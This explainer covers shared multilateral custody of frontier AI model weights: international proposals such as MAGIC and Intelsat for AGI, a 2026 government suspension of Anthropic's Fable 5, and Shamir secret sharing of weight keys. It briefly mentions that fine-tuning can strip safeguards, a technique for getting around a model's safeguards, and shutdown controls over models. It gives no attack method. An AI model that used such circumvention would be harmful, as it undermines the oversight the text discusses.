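# Shared multilateral custody of the most capable AI models

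## What shared custody is and what it is meant to prevent

Shared multilateral custody is an arrangement in which no single company or state can use, copy or alter an AI model without the consent of several other, independent parties. Its advocates would apply it to frontier models, the ones at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. It would be a middle course between publishing a model for anyone to download and keeping it to oneself, as developers do now. No frontier model has been under shared custody. So far there are only written proposals, some technical experiments on much smaller models, and the record of older institutions through which states have shared control of other things.

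### Weights and copies

A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly each part of an input counts toward the output. The weights are set by training. Software runs an example through the model's layers, measures how far the output is from the desired one, sends a correction back through the layers and adjusts the weights slightly, then repeats this with the next example. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips running for months, and few organisations can pay for it.

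Running or fine-tuning a finished model costs far less than training it. Running the model, called inference, passes an input forward through the layers to produce an output and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning resumes training with a small set of new examples, to add a skill or change how the model behaves. It can also strip out safeguards. Developers have tried to build models that resist this kind of tampering, but according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes. Anyone who obtains the file can therefore run or modify the model without paying for the original training.

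The file is also easy to copy, and a copy works as well as the original. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the copy problem: once someone shares information, the recipient controls what happens to it, and usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on. The model's developer cannot switch a copy off or find out where it is. *Beyond the binary*, a report on published models by the European think tank CFG, says that they come with "no undo button". A licence may give the developer a right to sue, but it does not prevent misuse, and the developer may never hear of it.

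### Open release and sole control

When developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download (open weights), researchers can study how the model works, small firms can adapt it, and countries with no frontier developer can build on it. But people who want help with a cyberattack or a pathogen can also download the weights and fine-tune the safeguards away.

A single developer also decides whether to publish a model. Bluemke and colleagues, drawing on the researcher Elizabeth Seger, point out that a company that publishes a model with both civilian and harmful uses has made a major governance decision on everyone's behalf. Other developers' caution does little to change the result. CFG gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had flagged its new Opus 4 for a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.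 Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published an updated R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. CFG grants that those benchmarks do not match the risk measures Anthropic used, so the comparison is loose. Still, nothing obliged the two companies to apply the same standard.

Keeping the weights private avoids all this but creates a different problem, because a government can order the developer to cut off foreign users. The US government did so on Friday 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon that cited national security without explaining the concern in detail. It forbade access to Fable 5 and its stronger sibling Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United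 States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood the concern to be a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. It complied, but argued that the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described the order as Washington's most significant step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal vetting of such models.

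Someone who worries mainly about misuse could find the episode reassuring. A government believed the model was dangerous, and the model became unavailable the same evening, which would have been impossible if its weights had been published. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected that this order followed no transparent statutory process. But one government made the decision for users in every country, and according to Anthropic, that government had offered only verbal evidence.

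A company can also come under pressure to allow uses it refuses. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts how Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over the use of frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was designated a "supply chain risk" and went to court. RUSI objects that such disputes leave almost everyone outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say in the outcome. When a company has sole control of a model, both the company and the state that governs it have to be trustworthy.

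### Possession, authority and use

"Sharing a model" can mean several things, which proposals often blur. *Position Paper* (2024) argues that access to models should be a key concern in AI governance, and usefully describes access in terms of which groups get which style of access to which parts of a model. For custody, the important distinctions are between possession of the weights, authority over decisions about them, and use of the running model. An arrangement can share any one of these without changing the others.

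Open release gives people possession of a model without shared control over it. Everyone who downloaded R1 has the complete file and full authority over their own copy, but they had no vote on its release and have no say over what others do with theirs. Having the file also doesn't guarantee much use of it, because serving a large model to many people takes a lot of chips. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity under US control, 15% under China's and 5% under the European Union's.

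Fable 5 is an example of shared use without shared custody. The model had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic, and they could ask it nearly anything until they lost access one evening. They had no copy of the model and no say in the decision. A treaty that promised partner countries generous access to an American model, but nothing more, would leave them in the same position.

Authority is the hardest to share by itself. Bluemke and colleagues imagine an AI firm that gives an outside body a share in governing its model to prove that it complies with a law or norm. The outside body would learn how and when the firm uses the model, but it would not need to hold the weights or run the model for its own purposes. If the firm keeps an ordinary, complete copy on its own machines, though, the outside body depends on the law to make the firm seek its consent. In June 2026 the US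 government could rely on its own courts and penalties, but a foreign partner or an international body would often have nothing comparable.

Shared custody is meant to close that gap by tying authority to possession, so that the model will not run unless enough of the parties cooperate. Each party might hold part of the key to the encrypted weights, or part of the model itself. The quorum is the number of parties that must agree before the model can run, written "t of n" for t parties out of n.

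### Where the idea came from

Methods for computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them go back to 1978. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate jointly on data that none of them can read alone, dates from 1982. Researchers began applying such methods to the control of AI models much more recently.

Martic, Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, posed this question in nearly its present form in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018). They asked whether two or more parties could train a model together so that every pass through it, in training and inference, required each party's consent. They were largely concerned about commercial theft, because a model that has taken months or years to train is valuable. They judged the cryptographic methods far too slow for training large networks. By the figures they cite, each multiplication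 took over 1,000 times more computation under one method and over 24 times more under the other. They instead proposed dividing the model's layers among the parties, although this gave a weaker guarantee.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) applied the idea to rivalry between AI developers. "Shareable execution control" is the twenty-fifth of its 29 research directions, and its simplest example is a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords. The paper imagines two organisations, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute, each nervous about the risks the other might take with a new AI technology. Alpha grants Beta some direct control over how Alpha uses the technology, and Beta does the same in return. Neither has to trust the other's judgement, and both have less reason to race. The main argument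 for why a leading developer might accept shared custody is still that it gives up some freedom in return for some control over its rival.

Critch and Krueger also identify two risks in this arrangement. If the parties disagree about whether the system is working properly, they may shut down their parts so often that the system becomes useless and nobody has a reason to share it. If the system works well and society comes to depend on it, the power to stop it could be used as a weapon. They therefore want only highly secure and trustworthy institutions to hold this power, and want it to be revocable. They leave the voting rule open. Some systems might require every overseer to agree before a shutdown, while others might let any single overseer order one. Describing control as "shared" therefore doesn't specify how many overseers must agree to a shutdown.

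By 2023 the idea was being discussed alongside other tools for controlling information. Bluemke and colleagues compare shared governance of a model to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys, and suggest it for groups that pool data, chips or talent and want a say in how the profits are divided. They also note that any institution overseeing sensitive information, including a model's custodian, could misuse it and so needs oversight itself. Requiring several parties to act together is one answer, provided they do not collude.

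In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) then included "shared model governance" as a separate topic in a survey of the field. They define it as distributing control over a model's training or inference so that neither can proceed unless all parties agree. They list model splitting, cryptographic computation and trusted hardware (processors built to keep code and data hidden from the machine's own operator) as ways to achieve it. They found little earlier work on splitting models for this purpose, reported that the best encrypted methods ran about 100 times slower than ordinary ones, and described the hardware route as hypothetical. After six years the idea had a definition and a research agenda, but nobody had shown it working on a large model.

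That definition is also narrower than custody has to be. It requires unanimity, while many proposals would require only a quorum, and it covers training and inference but does not mention copying. If one party can take a complete, readable copy of the model, the right to refuse a training run gives the others little control over it.

### Who holds the strongest models

As of December 2026, the strongest public models belong to three American companies, and none is in shared custody. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the index from the research group Epoch AI has the same top two.

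Governments and companies have been moving toward more oversight, which is different from shared custody. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading companies issued a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes it in many respects and describes it as a voluntary path toward self-regulation, so the companies keep their authority. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Such oversight could let inspectors examine a model without giving them a key to it. The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint goes further by proposing that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, talent and data to build their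 own frontier model, but it remains a plan.

### Two tests

An arrangement for custody has to do two jobs, and it can succeed at one while failing at the other.

A custody arrangement should limit proliferation, the spread of dangerous capability to actors whom nobody can restrain. Open release fails to do this because it gives the model to anyone who wants it. Control by a single company does better for as long as the company can prevent theft of the model file. How well shared custody does depends partly on what a single careless, bribed or hacked party could give away. Protecting the file is not enough, however, if other developers release models with the same capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months before. If that gap holds,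 perfect custody of one model would delay proliferation by some months, unless the arrangement also covers the developers who release open-weight models.

Shared custody should also limit capture, in which one actor or a small group takes effective control for its own ends. Sole control fails this almost by definition, because one actor already has control. Open release does better because nobody can withdraw the model from everyone else, though those with the most chips still get the most out of it. Under shared custody, the risk of capture depends on the smallest group that could run or change the model against the wishes of the rest. A party that cannot run the model alone may also be able to extort the others by refusing its consent, the shutdown threat that worried Critch and Krueger.

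The quorum, or the number of states that must agree before the model can be used, affects the risks of both misuse by a faction and theft. Suppose five states share custody and any three can authorize use. Three of them could then turn the model against the other two, and a thief would need to compromise only three. Requiring all five to agree would make both much harder, but it would also let any one government stop the model for everyone.

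## The proposals for joint ownership

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for states to develop frontier AI together. The plans differ over which countries belong, who trains the model, who holds the weights and what other developers may still build. Most propose that members share costs and access but do not specify how many must consent before anyone can use the weights. Only "Intelsat for AGI", published in January 2026, proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among member states.

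### Five plans and their aims

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose the most restrictive plan, under which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people can. The proposers think that testing a finished model may come too late, because a system could gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. They point out that states regulate biological weapons without building them first. MAGIC would start by trying to make provably safe equivalents of models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and would move on to more capable models only if that worked.

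"CERN for AI" is a looser label, borrowed from the European particle physics laboratory. Many people have used it, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out what it could mean. CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor let countries pool money for equipment that few could afford alone, and a large cluster of AI chips is expensive in the same way. The shared cluster could serve any large AI research project, or it could be reserved for safety research or for public goods such as clean energy. It could also train frontier models, the only use that raises the question of custody.

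Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote that paper, later developed the frontier version into a more detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield argues that CERN is a poor comparison because particle physics has little military use, while frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset. Belfield prefers to compare the plan to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The United States leads that programme, and allies pay to join at different tiers, which determine how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how early they get aircraft. Belfield therefore calls the plan a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", but notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

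Belfield also ranks such a partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, but the low ranking for feasibility is significant because Belfield advocates the plan.

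*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry, Bello et al., 2025) addresses "AI bridge powers", countries that would otherwise depend on the United States or China. They have researchers, data and some chips, but none can sustain frontier development alone. A country that imports a closed model can lose access to it, while one that relies on open weights stays behind the frontier. A national champion would be expensive and would probably stay behind too. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 fits the concern about losing access. Answering questions in August, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no right of appeal.

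"Intelsat for AGI" is a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. His other main aim is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's central compromise, in which other countries get meaningful influence over a small number of decisions and the United States runs the project day to day. Forethought calls the series work in progress and does not currently plan to take it further, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to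 be wrong.

### Who would belong

MAGIC would be open to every country. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it with a first group of supporters, as long as they promised early on that all other countries could join. MAGIC would need many members because a ban on outside development works only where governments enforce it. But wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so they suggest that many countries take part in the ban and fewer in the most advanced research. A small member state could therefore give up frontier training at home and have no access to the research that replaces it. In return it would get a share of the benefits and, they hope, a safer world.

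Sastry and colleagues' proposal would also let rival countries take part. The countries could raise their investments in step, each watching what the others do. A country that has invested heavily in the joint project is less likely to be hiding another of the same size, though this inference is more reliable for a country with a tight budget than for one that could afford two projects.

Belfield rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage. The partnership would instead bring together the United States and allied democracies. Belfield's candidates include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, such as France or the Netherlands. Companies would also be members, including the chip designer Nvidia and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. To reassure China, which would remain outside,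 the partnership could send it redacted risk assessments and perhaps eventually admit inspectors, as parties to an arms control treaty do.

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, is left out to make China more likely to join later. China, Taiwan, other countries and large companies could buy in as non-founding members, but the companies would have no vote. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one nation from making all the decisions.

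MacAskill also writes that the group might start with a few democracies, which would first agree among themselves and then negotiate with Washington together to gain bargaining power. Abecassis and colleagues propose that such countries go further and build a model without Washington. Their blueprint does not fix a list of members and allows different levels of involvement, from founder to research partner.

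### Who would build the model

MAGIC would employ its own scientists at one of the most secure sites on Earth. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut its sensitive systems off from the internet, keep groups of researchers separate, and bar researchers from similar work after they leave. They say the site should be on neutral ground and mention Singapore as a possibility. They admit that putting everyone in one institution could slow safety research, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though this would somewhat weaken security and control.

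MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would contract the work out to one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise do. That would put the project well ahead of any competitor and give companies a reason to take part. It would also speed up AI development, at least at first, which MacAskill accepts in return for being able to stop and start development later.

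Belfield's partnership would also rely on companies, but it would begin with a pilot. The members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger cluster and a new model, and so on with each generation of chips. This way, governments would not have to commit to the full cost before they know whether the arrangement works.

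The US government would make the final decisions. Belfield considers requiring consensus, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by financial contribution, but all three could lead to deadlock or to the United States being outvoted. Allies would more likely be consulted or just notified. They would have some influence because they could object or withdraw their money and cooperation, but once the model exists, withdrawing would not stop the United States from using it.

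A partnership of bridge powers would have a harder problem, because its members would start with few chips. Abecassis and colleagues cite Epoch AI data for October 2025, when the G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap if other countries did not add chips too. The blueprint projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

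Abecassis and colleagues answer that bridge powers do not have to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and they count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. A partnership could probably build a useful model this way. But much of the hardware would still come from American companies, so the US government could obstruct the project without joining it.

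European governments have shown some interest in the general idea. France and the Netherlands said in a September 2026 text (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) that they wanted more targeted European action on developing frontier models and on access to them. This falls well short of a commitment to build a model jointly.

### Who would own and hold the weights

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would own MAGIC's weights. The security rules suggest that the weights would stay inside the facility and that members would mostly receive the models' outputs. The first outputs would be scientific, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with other countries. If MAGIC later developed safe general-purpose systems, member states might deploy them and share the profits. They do not explain who would authorise this or how an opposing state could prevent it.

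*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a later policy paper, gives MAGIC an emergency "kill switch". Regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would rehearse this in regular drills. The power to stop a model could protect members from an accident, but it would not give each of them a say over what the model does day to day.

Belfield is more specific about where the weights would go. They could stay in the central cluster, and people in member countries would use the model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country. That body could fine-tune the model for local purposes and offer it to users there. Sastry and colleagues had already sketched both options, and they call the secure transfer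 of weights an extremely challenging problem.

Belfield compares the second route to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under international inspection. An International AI Agency would similarly monitor the licensed bodies for illicit copies and for fine-tuning that adds dangerous abilities. The comparison is limited because inspectors can detect that diverted uranium is missing, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on the security of the machines and on records of their activity.

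Sending out the weights would make allies less dependent on the United States. If a licensed Dutch agency had held a working copy of Fable 5 in June 2026, it could have kept serving Dutch users after Anthropic switched the model off, provided the Dutch government allowed it. But each licensed body would be another place to steal the model from, and a thief would need to break into only the least secure one. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and that holding off a determined state takes level four or five. A dozen agencies would each need a level of security that the leading companies had not reached.

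Under this arrangement, each licensed body would have a complete copy of the model and could physically run it without anyone else's consent. Only its licence and the inspectors would restrain the body from doing so. The members would have no joint control over any copy, so this isn't shared custody in the strict sense.

Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide how to make the model available. They could license it, run it centrally and give members access, publish it openly, or combine these. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. Its main aim is to ensure that members never lose access. Open release would achieve that very well, but it would also make it impossible to keep the model from dangerous users.

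Under Intelsat for AGI, the organisation would own the models and other intellectual property, even if a contractor built them. The weights would be encrypted, with each founding member holding a part, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill wants this mainly to protect against the United States, which might otherwise seize full control once AGI existed. This is the clearest case of shared custody among the five plans, but it is proposed only "if technically feasible". The contractor is also a weak point, because a company would normally have a readable copy of the model while training it, and encrypting the weights afterwards would not secure copies already made.

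### What would happen to development outside

MAGIC would make it illegal for anyone else to train a model using more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are simple calculations such as additions or multiplications. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would need little new domestic monitoring, because those companies already track the size of training runs. Later, members would also have to track AI chips, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

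The cap is very low for frontier models. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the cap, so no company could legally have repeated even that run. Miotti would add a middle tier, in which developers could train models below the cap under supervision. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the cap to need lowering over time, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. They set aside whether governments would agree to the ban, and do not draft the laws it would need.

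A ban on training also wouldn't cover models that people already have. Meta used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3, according to Belfield, and published the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them could keep running the model after a ban took effect. If governments wait longer to impose a ban, the models it doesn't cover will be more capable.

MacAskill's plan is unclear about whether members could train frontier models outside the joint project. In the summary, members would "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". Under the draft treaty at the end, a member could train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the organisation approved and the developer accepted oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The summary's ban would give the organisation control of every frontier model its members produced,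 while the treaty could leave some very large models in the sole possession of private companies. Countries outside the organisation would get benefits for staying below the limit and would be shut out of AI-related trade if they did not.

Belfield would limit independent frontier training through the supply of chips rather than a legal ban. If the partnership did well, chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively, for a specified period. The partnership would train a frontier model on these chips, then pass the chips on to licensed bodies while it bought the next generation. Independent companies could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Outsiders would be perhaps one generation of chips behind, so the effect at the frontier could be much the same as a ban. Belfield acknowledges that the number of frontier projects might fall from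 about four to one, which would concentrate power further.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that the bridge powers add a frontier developer of their own, without restricting American and Chinese companies or anyone else. This could make it harder for one country to dominate AI, but the partnership could not slow the spread of dangerous capability, however well it guarded its own weights. A CERN for AI need not restrict outsiders either. Sastry and colleagues think that bringing much of frontier development into one institution might make safety and security easier to ensure, but warn that it would radically expand the power of international organisations. In the worst case, they write, an oppressive or illegitimate government could monopolise the technology. They also see no widespread agreement on how states should govern such an institution.

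### Shares in a company

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model that builds on existing companies. One or more corporations would develop AGI, and investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. The model also includes stronger corporate governance, protection against expropriation and a regulatory framework set by government. It has an advantage if AGI is close, because selling shares takes far less time than founding an international organisation.

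Shares spread the profits widely and may give some foreign governments a reason to want the company to succeed, but they don't spread control of the model in the same way. The company would still hold the weights, and the government of the country where it operates could still give it orders. If a Dutch pension fund had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, it would have had a claim on the company's profits but could not have turned Fable 5 back on. Intelsat for AGI would also sell equity to outsiders, but unlike Bostrom's model, it includes encryption that would stop the company, or its government, from using the weights alone.

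### What governments have asked for

In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a proposal for supervision published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, but it does not propose giving that institution any share of the weights.

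The signatories also had limited power over the developers concerned. As Stanciuc reported, neither the United States nor China had signed. On 9 November, a smaller group of nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, signed a follow-up with nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) records their commitments to a common framework for evaluating models, independent testing and sharing information about incidents. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and would operate these mechanisms themselves.

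### The plans compared

| Plan | Members | Who would hold the weights | Development outside | What the plan specifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries | Not stated; probably the central facility | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | Joint funding and supervision |
| CERN for AI | Varies; could include rivals | A central project, or licensed bodies with full copies | No ban required | Joint funding |
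| US-led allied partnership | United States, allies and companies | A central cluster in the United States, and possibly licensed bodies with full copies | No ban; partnership gets the newest chips first | Joint funding, with the United States deciding |
| Bridge-power blueprint | Countries other than the United States and China | Left to the founders | Unrestricted | Joint funding and development |
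| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others can buy in | Founding members, each with part of the encrypted weights | Banned in the summary; allowed with approval in the draft treaty | Joint control of the weights, if technically feasible |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | The company | Several companies may compete | Joint funding through shares |
| September 2026 call | 21 countries and the European Commission | The developers, as now | Allowed, with mandatory testing | Supervision |

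## Splitting the key to encrypted weights

MacAskill's two-thirds rule (six of the nine founding states) would require splitting the key to the encrypted weights. The mathematics for this dates from 1979, and the organisation that runs the internet's top-level directory has used it since 2010. Storing a model this way is fairly easy, but running it securely is much harder because a computer normally needs readable weights to run a model.

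### From a finished model to a locked one

A group of states could lock and later run a model in five steps:

1. When training ends, the developer encrypts the weights with a long random key and erases every readable copy.
2. A program splits the key into shares, one for each keyholder, and erases the key.
3. Each keyholder stores its share separately, ideally on a device with no network connection. The encrypted weights can stay in an ordinary data center, because they are useless without the key.
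4. When someone wants to run the model, each keyholder decides whether to contribute its share. The model stays locked until t of the n keyholders do.
5. A machine that the keyholders have approved combines the shares, decrypts the weights in its memory and starts the model. When it stops, it erases the key and the readable weights.

The keyholders split the key rather than the weights because the standard method of splitting a secret makes each share as large as the secret. A share of a key fits on a smart card, while a share of the weights could take up hundreds of gigabytes.

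The first two steps require a lot of trust. Whoever generates the key could keep a copy, and the developer could leave readable weights on a backup disk. Members can deal with the first risk by having a tamper-resistant device generate and split the key in front of witnesses from every state. The second risk is harder to deal with, since nobody can prove that a file has no other copies.

Non-state organizations can also hold keys. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that funders, research partners and groups that protect vulnerable people could jointly approve research on especially sensitive models.

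### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, this would take 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so one can choose a type of curve that takes as many points to determine as there are people in the quorum. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder gets a different point on the curve.

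Suppose three states want any two of them to be able to unlock a model, and the key is the number 11. (A real key would be nearly 80 digits long.) They choose a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. They also work modulo 17, which means that they divide every result by 17 and keep only the remainder. The shares are:

- State 1: 11 + 5 = 16
- State 2: 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4
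- State 3: 11 + 15 = 26, which leaves 9

To recover the key, States 1 and 2 find the slope, 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. They then go back one step from State 1's point and get 16 − 5 = 11. States 2 and 3 find the slope from 9 − 4 = 5 and go back two steps from State 2's point to get 4 − 10 = −6, which is also 11 modulo 17. The points of States 1 and 3 are two steps apart and differ by 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so the slope is 5 and the key is again 16 − 5 = 11.

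State 1 can't learn anything about the key from its share alone. It knows that the line passes through 16 at x = 1, but a key of 0 would fit with a slope of 16, a key of 3 with a slope of 13, and so on. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one line through that point, and all these lines are equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share doesn't contain the missing information.

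For a quorum of t, the formula has t − 1 random coefficients, and the modulus p is a prime number larger than both the key and the number of keyholders:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Keyholders can also replace their shares without changing the key by choosing a new random curve that crosses the axis at the same point. In the example, a new slope of 3 would give shares of 14, 0 and 3. A thief who stole State 1's old share, 16, and later State 2's new one, 0, would combine them and get 15, the wrong key. Replacing shares also helps when a state leaves the group. Nobody can force it to forget its share, but the others can replace theirs and destroy the old ones.

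A split key is still vulnerable when it is reassembled for use. Shamir describes a company whose cheque-signing device uses any three executives' cards to make a temporary copy of the signing key, which it later destroys. Someone who had tampered with the device could keep that copy and sign cheques without the executives from then on.

Threshold decryption uses a shared key without ever putting it together. The members encrypt the key to the weights with a second, master key, and split the master key into shares. The master key is a weighted sum of the shares. For States 1 and 2 above, it is twice the first share minus the second: 32 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. Each state can therefore do part of the decryption with its own share and send only the result, which a machine combines with the other states' results. But the machine still ends up with the key to the weights, so threshold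 decryption protects the keyholders' shares better than it protects the model.

### How large a quorum

A larger quorum makes the key harder to steal and the model easier to block. Suppose there are nine keyholders, and each independently has a 10% chance of losing its share to a thief. With a quorum of six, the key leaks if thieves get at least six shares:

P(leak) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 9, or about 0.006%

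Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k keyholders out of nine. If each keyholder also has an independent 10% chance of refusing to cooperate, four refusals are enough to lock the model, and the chance of this is about 0.8%. The same calculation for other quorums gives:

| Quorum | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that the model is locked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
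| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | one in a billion | 61% |

Shamir recommends requiring a bare majority of shares for robust storage. If any five of nine shares can recover the key, the group can lose four and still recover it, and a thief who steals four learns nothing about it. There is a good case for a somewhat higher threshold for AI weights, because states can resolve a refusal through negotiation but can't undo a leak. On these assumptions, requiring all nine to agree would make the model nearly unusable.

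The 10% figures are only illustrative, and the assumption of independence is the bigger problem. Allied states share intelligence, buy security equipment from some of the same companies and often depend on the same powerful partner. One spy, software flaw or diplomatic threat could affect several at once. Five of MacAskill's nine founders are members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

As an extreme case, suppose those five always lose their shares together, with a probability of 10%, while the other four remain independent. A thief with the five shares needs only one more, so the chance of a leak rises from 0.006% to about 3.4%. If the five also refuse together 10% of the time, the chance of a locked model rises from 0.8% to about 10%. The true figures would probably fall in between, but the simple formula clearly makes a quorum of close allies look much stronger than it is.

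The five could also unlock the model legitimately if one other founder consented. Including a rival such as China would make theft and collusion less likely to affect all the founders at once, but a rival would have more reasons to refuse.

### Where the weights become readable

Encryption protects the weights in storage and while they travel over a network, but it "does nothing for data in use", as the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Once the quorum releases the key, someone who can read the machine's memory can copy the weights and no longer needs the keyholders. Some methods avoid decrypting the weights or divide the model between machines, but they also have drawbacks.

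The usual answer is trusted hardware. A processor sets aside a protected area, encrypts the memory it uses and blocks the machine's other software from looking inside. Schneier explains that this separates the company that runs the chip, the chipmaker that secures it and the customer that controls the data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that protecting AI systems this way requires restricted input and output channels, so that weights can't leave by accident or through an attack.

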